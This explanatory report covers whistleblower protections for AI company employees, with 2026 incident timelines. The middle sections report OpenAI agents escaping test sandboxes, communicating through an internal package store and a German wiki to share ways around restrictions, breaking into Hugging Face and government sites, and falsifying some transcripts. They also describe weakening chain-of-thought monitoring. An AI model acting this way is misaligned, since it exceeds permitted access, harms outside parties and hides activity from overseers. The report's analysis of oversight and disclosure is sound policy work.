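# Whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies

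## What whistleblower protection is, and the gap it left at AI companies

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that stops an employer from punishing a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who makes such a report to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, board member or regulator. The punishment, known in law as retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay and any other harm an employer inflicts because of the report.

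Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observes that most information about these companies' practices comes from what the companies choose to disclose. Employees who speak up are one of the few other sources.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of their complaints was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). California responded in September 2025 with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial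 Intelligence Act, and members of Congress have introduced bills. The older laws remain in force, and for many reports they are still the only protection AI employees have.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

Almost everywhere in the United States, employment is "at will" by default, which means the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, and the worker may leave just as freely. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to that default. An employee fired over a report that no exception covers has no more legal protection than one fired for no reason.

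Judges created one of the exceptions. In California, for instance, a dismissed employee can sue if the firing violated a fundamental public policy, but the employee has to identify that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. Legislatures created the rest, though Congress has never passed a general whistleblower protection law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces how Congress added protections sector by sector, covering nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Enron collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act. Before 2025, no American statute provided whistleblower protections specific to AI.

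A whistleblower law sets out whom it protects, what they may report, and who may receive the report. A report that meets all three conditions is a protected disclosure, and failing to meet one usually means losing the protection.

Each choice involves tradeoffs. Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors as well as employees would strengthen accountability, but developers might have to build extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for them. They also cite a survey of laws in several jurisdictions, which found that many protect only reports of illegal conduct. A clear and secure channel to the recipient helps the whistleblower and makes trade secrets or security-sensitive details less likely to leak.

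### The patchwork before 2025

Five bodies of American law come up most often in discussions of whistleblowing at AI companies. The table lists the two parts of the Dodd-Frank whistleblower protections separately because one covers retaliation and the other covers contracts. Both involve the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock and bond markets.

| Law | Whom it protects | For reporting what | To whom | What it does |
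|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal civil servants | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Anyone, if the material is not secret; otherwise mainly inspectors general, the Special Counsel and, within limits, Congress | Bars retaliation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of companies with publicly registered securities, and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | Bars retaliation |
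| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of public or private companies | A possible breach of federal securities law | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation happens | Bars retaliation; double back pay |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, employee or not | A possible breach of securities law | SEC staff | Bars contracts and threats that impede the report |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California, public and private | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it | Bars retaliation; penalty of up to $10,000 |
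| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (2016) | Employees, contractors and consultants | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |

Only the Whistleblower Protection Act lists danger to the public as a separate subject. The protections in every other row apply only if somebody has broken a law, or if the employee at least reasonably thinks so.

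### An engineer with a dangerous model

Suppose that in early 2025 an engineer at a privately held AI company in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Managers see the result and order training to continue. No law requires them to stop. The engineer tells a supervisor, but nothing changes, so the engineer considers calling a federal official.

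**The Whistleblower Protection Act** covers this kind of warning, but only from federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so it does not protect the engineer. Its text in the U.S. Code protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. If the engineer had run the same tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, the Act would probably have covered the warning. It would not have done so at the National Security Agency, because the Act excludes the intelligence agencies and the FBI, along with posts that involve making policy. Private companies build most of the models, and Bommasani and colleagues find that private employees generally have weaker protection than public ones.

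**Sarbanes-Oxley** does not protect the engineer, for two reasons. The first is that the engineer's employer is private, and the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. This obstacle now affects fewer AI companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta have long been public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety work, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*.

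A stock-market listing does not solve the other problem, which is that the law may not cover what the engineer reports. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, of breaches of SEC rules, and of fraud against shareholders. A report that a model is dangerous does not fall into these categories by itself, but it might if the company has told investors something false about the model. If a listed developer's annual report stated that every model passes a biosecurity test before training continues, and the engineer knew otherwise, a complaint to a supervisor could qualify as a report of fraud. Luskin makes a similar point about Dodd-Frank, which AI employees can use when a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. If the developer had made no promises to its shareholders, the engineer would have no such violation to report.

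Dodd-Frank does cover private companies, since they sell securities too. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited its retaliation remedy to people who have reported to the SEC. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), that report must now be in writing and come before the retaliation. The engineer went to a supervisor first, as most people would. If the company fired the engineer before they had reported to the SEC in writing, the Dodd-Frank claim would fail, even if the complaint had been about securities fraud.

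**Rule 21F-17** forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The SEC has applied it widely. In 2021 it charged Guggenheim Securities over a compliance manual that barred staff from contacting any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department, and in 2023 it charged a privately held company, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. Whistleblowers relied on federal securities law in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it covers only communication with the SEC. A contract that forbade the engineer to discuss pathogen tests with health officials would not breach it.

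**California Labor Code 1102.5** comes closest. According to FindLaw's text of the section, it protects private employees, including when they report internally to a superior and when reporting problems is part of their job. It also bars retaliation against someone who the employer believes may make a disclosure but has not yet done so, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance to employers. An employee who is wrong about the law is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

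But the belief has to be about an actual statute, rule or regulation, and in this example there is none. California does let whistleblowers report one kind of danger, unsafe working conditions, according to a notice to staff at CSUDH, the state university's Dominguez Hills campus. That helps employees whose own workplace is hazardous, but does little for those who fear harm to strangers. Section 1102.5 also leaves employers free to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and test results on an unreleased model could easily count as a trade secret.

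**The trade-secret immunity** addresses that last problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The engineer suspects no violation, so the immunity does not apply. Where it does apply, it protects only against a lawsuit or a prosecution, so the company can still fire the person. The provision also refers only to trade-secret law, so a company could still argue that the employee broke a confidentiality contract.

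The judge-made exception does not protect the engineer either, because it also requires a policy rooted in existing law. The company could therefore lawfully dismiss the engineer for the warning. The result would have been much the same in most other states; Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception. They also cite a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. A person who breaks into another company's computers commits a crime, but the employee would have been predicting that a model might do so, not reporting that someone had.

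### Illegal and dangerous

The same gap exists when a company breaks its own safety policy. Frontier developers publish policies that state which tests a model must pass before release. Bommasani and colleagues observe that releasing a model in breach of such a policy may be clearly risky without violating any existing law. They suggest that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity.

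Lawmakers have usually limited protection to reports of suspected lawbreaking, partly because a judge can check a statute and decide whether the employee had grounds to think someone broke it. Danger is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and people who work on frontier models sincerely disagree about how dangerous the models are. If the law protected every such opinion, an employer could hardly dismiss a pessimistic researcher without facing a lawsuit, and each suit might bring confidential research into court.

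The Whistleblower Protection Act addresses most of this objection. Disagreement with a lawful policy decision does not count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals illegality, danger or another of the listed wrongs. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the facts the employee knew, or could readily have found out, could reach the same conclusion. The danger must also be both substantial and specific, so a general fear of AI would not qualify. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has protected such disclosures for decades, and courts have not taken that wording to mean that an employee must wait for a catastrophe. A contested result from a model evaluation would probably be harder to judge than a cracked pipe. Even so, the standard is old and has case law behind it, and extending it to private AI companies would be a smaller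 step than the objection implies.

### Two things an AI employee might report

The engineer in the example has found a hidden safety failure, meaning dangerous model behaviour or a broken safety commitment that a company knows about but has not disclosed. Most of the debate about AI whistleblowers is about reports of such failures.

An employee might also discover an insider power grab, an attempt by people inside an AI company or a government to gain control through AI while evading the lawful checks on them. For example, an executive might quietly ask a few engineers to train a model that favours the executive's interests whenever it advises customers or officials, and to leave this out of the documentation. The model would then have a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition built into an AI system to serve one person's or group's interests.

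There is a good case for one set of rules that covers both kinds of report. The witnesses are likely to be similar people with access to a model's training and test results, and they face the same confidentiality contracts and risk of dismissal. Both kinds of report can also involve conduct that is dangerous but not illegal. For example, an executive who alters a model's loyalties may not break any law that an engineer could identify. In federal employment law, the same clause protects civil servants who report a danger to public health or safety and those who report an "abuse of authority". Employees of private AI companies had no general equivalent of either protection.

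Reports of a hidden safety failure and reports of a power grab differ most in who should receive them. For a safety failure, a supervisor or a regulator is often a sensible first choice. In a power grab, the supervisor may be taking part, and if officials are involved, so may the agency that would normally receive the complaint. If the law protects only reports made to those people, the employee would then have to report to the conspirators to be protected.

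## Working out who would notice a problem first

Whistleblower protections do little good unless the people they protect know something that others don't. Advocates of protection for AI staff usually claim that employees will see a model behave dangerously well before any regulator or customer does. If that is wrong, inspections or mandatory incident reports might do more good. The claim can be checked against a series of incidents in 2026, most of them at OpenAI.

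### Why employees should see it first

AI companies train and test a model, and often use it internally, before anyone outside can use it. Some models are never released. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased research prototype drove most of the attack. No customer could have complained about this model because, according to the technical report the company published in August, only a small number of OpenAI staff used it and there was never a plan to release it.

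Models may also run with the fewest safeguards during this period. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test that led to the break-in so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Anthropic has said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

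The evidence also stays inside the company, because the logs of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked are stored on the company's servers. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI about several incidents in August and complained in September that the company had failed to release the logs.

Regulators mostly see what companies send them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, but the EU's AI Office depends on the developer to send the report. Benton (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that some members of the European Parliament want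 the office to use its own powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

Employees are therefore in the best position to see problems, but to give a warning, someone has to notice an odd event, understand what caused it and how serious it is, and then tell a person who can act. In 2026, different people often took these steps, weeks or months apart.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

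OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they could reach from the sandbox. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sighting by a person in the report, and it came more than six weeks before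 the break-in.

An automated tool raised an alarm on June 27 after it detected agents scanning the research network for open entry points. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By then, agents had held administrator credentials for Artifactory for about a day.

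On July 4 the agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, reported the flaw to its vendor on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant, even though one of the company's teams had seen it in May and its responders had seen it in June.

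Agents got back onto the internet on July 8 through another flaw. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems using passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed online. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Scientific American reported that the company credited its own AI with an integral part in detecting and investigating the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible.

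OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's network. While investigating that intrusion, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. From this exchange OpenAI worked out that its agents were the attackers, and it announced this on July 21.

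OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour first, but it was the victim who discovered the break-in, and OpenAI understood what had happened only with the victim's help. The public learned of OpenAI's role 56 days after the internal team noticed the behaviour in May, but only one day after the company connected it to the break-in.

In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, stresses that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That is true, but the dates fit better with OpenAI being unaware of the incident than with OpenAI hiding it. However, the dates come from OpenAI, and the outside investigators who examined the incident did not review how OpenAI had handled it, because the company's terms excluded that.

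Whistleblower protection would probably have changed little in May. Someone on the internal team could have reported that agents were passing notes and reaching blocked websites, but this would have sounded like a curiosity from one experiment. By June 27, staff had more to report, because they knew that agents were moving through the network and that the run was going ahead anyway. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

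### The incidents that came out later

The incident that best supports the case for protecting employees began on May 24, when OpenAI agents working on what looks like a timed web-research test started posting on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and started deleting them as spam. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits, sharing answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The activity stopped on June 22.

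The moderator had noticed, but had no reason to suspect a swarm of AI agents. A group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They traced the edits to AI agents and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Volunteers then kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, as described in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

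People at OpenAI already knew about the wiki, though accounts differ on how long they had known. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout* that, according to two people familiar with the matter, officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers suspect OpenAI found out in June, because the posting stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site. OpenAI gave no date in its statement.

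Four people also told the two reporters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It explained its silence by saying that Hugging Face was a security incident because it had harmed outsiders, while the wiki was an example of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) of a kind it had disclosed before, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports.

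On this evidence, staff had noticed the wiki activity and knew whose agents were behind it, but the company had still told the public nothing. Some insiders talked to journalists, but their accounts appeared only after outside researchers had the story.

When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, nobody in Australia seems to have noticed. On June 18 the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review earlier training and tests. It emailed the agency that runs the portal on September 10, 84 days after the breach and almost four weeks after discovering it. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and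 the agency took until September 15 to tell Australia's cyber security service (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). For those four weeks, apparently only people at OpenAI knew that one of its models had entered a government health website.

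The same review found agents that had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including two run by the SEC. OpenAI announced this on September 25 and said the agents had reached only public information there. On the same day Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce had found its evidence on the open web.

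Outside testers found other cases. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the UK government's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 that agents running an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, identified a separate incident.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who told the public | Time from start to public disclosure |
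|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour around May 26 | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI on July 21 | 5 days for the breach, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| German wiki, from May 24 | The wiki's moderator, on June 2, who took it for spam | Outside researchers and Reuters, on September 4 | 103 days |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI staff, in mid-August | The Australian government, around September 24 | About 98 days |
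| American government websites | OpenAI staff; Transluce found further activity | OpenAI and Transluce, on September 25 | Unclear |
| Unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test | The UK's AI Security Institute | The Institute, on August 4 | Unclear |

Employees noticed the problem first in only two of the five rows, and both times they were reviewing old records. This is a weaker result than we would expect if the advocates' claim were true.

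The table is biased, though, because it can contain only incidents that became public. Each of these involved a website, service or account outside the developer's own network, where outsiders had some chance of finding traces. If a model deceives its testers or a manager skips a required test, outsiders have no such traces to find. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI quoting an employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The public record therefore probably understates how often staff notice a problem first, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

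### What fraud investigations show

Fraud offers a much longer record of who notices wrongdoing inside companies. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about their cases. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third, so tips from employees exposed roughly 22 percent of all the cases.

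Those figures come mostly from frauds that staff or managers commit against their own employer, and employers usually want to hear about these. A company that is hiding a safety failure does not want it reported.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) offers a closer comparison, because it studied frauds that companies were accused of committing. It traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent, industry regulators and the news media for 13 percent each, auditors for 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. Employees therefore exposed more of the frauds than industry regulators, auditors or the SEC did individually, but most of the frauds came to light through sources other than employees.

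They also found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, against 14 percent in other industries. Health-care employees can often collect a reward, because much of the industry's money comes from the government, and federal law lets a private person sue over false claims on public funds and keep a share of what the court awards. The comparison was not an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in other ways. For instance, many junior staff may handle fraudulent bills. But if rewards explain even part of the gap, then employees in the other industries also knew about frauds and kept quiet. The 14 percent would then be a poor measure of how often employees noticed fraud.

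These numbers may not apply to AI, for several reasons. Fraud is committed by people whose colleagues can watch them, and its victims usually lose money. A dangerous model may harm nobody until long after staff have seen the warning signs. Investigators can also establish afterward that a fraud took place, whereas researchers may never agree on whether a test result shows danger. Finally, both studies count only frauds that were exposed, so neither can show what share of all frauds employees knew about.

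The comparison with corporate fraud works better for broken commitments than for strange model behaviour. If managers publish a promise to run a safety test and then skip it, people made the decision, other people saw it happen, and there are documents. That looks much like corporate fraud, so I expect the fraud figures to be a rough guide. The figures are close to useless for predicting who would notice a message board that software agents have built inside a package store.

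### Compartments, monitors and outside evaluators

Critics of the first-observer claim can point out that an employee of a large AI company sees only a small part of it, and the Hugging Face incident supports them. One team saw the message board in May, on-call responders saw it in June, and other responders were repairing a broken server in July. The people in charge of incident response did not know everything that had happened, and any one of these employees could have reported only part of it.

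A fragment of information can still be useful if it reaches someone who can collect others. A regulator who had heard in June that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet could at least have asked what else the company had seen. More practically, a rule written only for safety researchers could easily leave out the security responders and research infrastructure staff who held some of these fragments.

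Another objection is that software now does most of the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators received some 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

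Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitoring now covers training and evaluation of its frontier models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

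If that estimate is right, automated monitors will be the first to detect many future failures, but an employee will still receive the alert and decide what to do about it. On June 27 the monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff let the run continue. The important witnesses for a whistleblower law may be the people who receive an alert and see how the company responds.

Monitors also miss problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, although OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its monitors read. OpenAI's newer model, Astra, may be harder to monitor. Nolan reported that OpenAI's own tests showed a substantial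 decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. When monitoring software detects less, finding problems depends more on staff happening to notice something odd, and they may not.

Outside evaluators, who now sometimes work on a company's premises, are the best alternative to employees. They see some of the same logs, and a company cannot fire them as it can its staff. The British institute, Irregular and Transluce all found incidents before the public knew of them.

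However, a company controls what evaluators can see inside it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove any non-public information from the report. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes, was generous with data, and invited the team back twice. METR also admits that it relies on good relations with AI companies, and that worries about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

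Evaluators also need employees to answer questions and explain what the data leave out. According to Koch, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in a disputed case in autumn 2026 had been a point of contact for an evaluator looking into the Hugging Face incident. If staff think they could be fired for answering frankly, embedded evaluators will learn less.

### Matching failures to observers

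Employees are most likely to notice a problem first when it stays inside the company, especially if it is a broken commitment, which outsiders have little chance of seeing. Once a model's dangerous behaviour reaches other people's systems, a victim or a researcher may well notice first, but staff may be the only people who can say whose model it was and how long the company has known.

Employees have no head start in noticing problems with products already on sale. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency described an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The user, the gym and the customer who lost a place were all in a better position to notice than anyone at the developer.

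The table below applies this to the main types of failure. It is based on the 2026 incidents where they offer a precedent, and otherwise on who has access to the evidence.

| Type of failure | Likely first observer | Who else might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Staff who run the tests | Outside evaluators, if the company gives them the model |
| Misbehaviour in training or testing that stays on the company's network | An automated monitor, then the staff who receive its alerts | Embedded evaluators, if it falls within their scope |
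| Misbehaviour that reaches outside systems | The victim, a website's moderator or an outside researcher; sometimes staff who review old logs | Regulators, once someone reports it |
| A skipped safety test or an ignored alert | Staff who ran the test, received the alert or attended the meeting | Almost nobody, unless a document leaks |
| A model whose reasoning monitors can no longer read reliably | Staff who build and check the monitors | Outside evaluators with access to the reasoning |
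| Misbehaviour in a product on sale | Users and the people it affects | The developer, through complaints and its own monitoring |
| An insider power grab | The few engineers whose help it requires | Possibly nobody, since the organisers would hide it |

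## Removing contracts that forbid criticism

An employee who sees managers skip a safety test may already have signed a contract that forbids talking about it. Non-disclosure agreements forbid revealing confidential information, such as test results, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticising the company, even with public information. A former employee who told a newspaper, "I left because I don't trust the company's leaders with this technology," would breach most non-disparagement agreements but not a typical non-disclosure agreement, because the statement reveals no confidential information.

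Hardly anyone wants AI companies to give up non-disclosure agreements altogether, because the companies need to protect their security arrangements and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). The disputes of 2024 and 2026 were mainly about contract terms that forbid criticism.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed OpenAI's terms for departing staff on May 17, 2024, and published leaked company documents five days later.

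OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. Employees earned these units gradually, and the ones they had already earned were their vested equity. Because OpenAI was private, staff could sell their units only when the company organised a sale.

OpenAI sent termination documents to employees who resigned. One letter told those with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep the units, according to text that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. A release of claims is a promise not to sue. Employers often ask for one and usually offer severance pay in return, but OpenAI offered departing employees only what they had already earned.

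Besides a promise not to sue, the agreement included a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, Piper wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms, according to Piper's account on Simon Willison's Weblog. The company could therefore still use the equity to punish criticism years after an employee signed.

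In two cases that Piper examined, the documents expired after seven days, which gave departing employees far less than 60 days to decide. Gizmodo summarises the leak as evidence of a pattern of high-pressure tactics. A week is not long to find an employment lawyer and have them read a complicated agreement, although it is roughly the legal minimum in California, where employers must allow at least five business days for legal advice on a separation agreement.

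The threat to the equity came from separate documents, the incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's units. These gave OpenAI broad power to cancel a former employee's units or bar that person from future sales. Being barred could hurt almost as much as cancellation, since the former employee would own units worth a great deal on paper but be unable to sell them.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) also describes the provision as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. OpenAI abandoned the threat before anyone tested it in a trial, so it is unknown whether a court would have enforced the provision.

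The secrecy clause made the other terms harder to challenge. Job applicants could not learn about the ban from people who had left, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice or because of a contract. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable future AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Four months later, Saunders signed a public letter criticising AI companies. While the agreement was secret, outsiders could not have known whether it was the reason for the earlier silence.

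### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever a human can. The New York Times valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million. He said it made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

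If both figures are right, the family had about $2 million in all. Kokotajlo could have kept all of it by signing, but then he could never have told the public why he had lost confidence in OpenAI. He refused to sign, even though this risked leaving the family with about $300,000.

After Piper's first report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Futurism pointed out that this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account of having given up a large sum by refusing to sign. Both accounts can be true, because Kokotajlo left believing that OpenAI would cancel his equity, as it had threatened in its documents, and the company had not yet done so. The threat could silence people about as well whether or not OpenAI would have carried it out.

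Someone who had spent five years at OpenAI would usually have had more equity to lose by refusing to sign than someone who had spent one, and would usually have known more about how the company handled risk. The agreement therefore put the most pressure on the people whose criticism would have been best informed.

### What Altman knew, and what OpenAI changed

On May 18, 2024, the day after the first report, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

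The leaked documents cast doubt on that. Business Insider reported that Altman signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, thirteen months before the apology. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the termination letter with the 60-day demand. In a message to employees, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, which would have been around the time Kokotajlo left.

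Altman's signature proves that he approved papers giving OpenAI this power, but not that he read the relevant passages or knew how staff were using them against departing employees. The evidence against Kwon is stronger because he signed a letter that stated the demand in plain language.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared to the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. This is one person's account, and Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

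OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first report. In a memo, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff take part in share sales on the same terms, which mattered because keeping vested units is worth little to someone who can never sell them.

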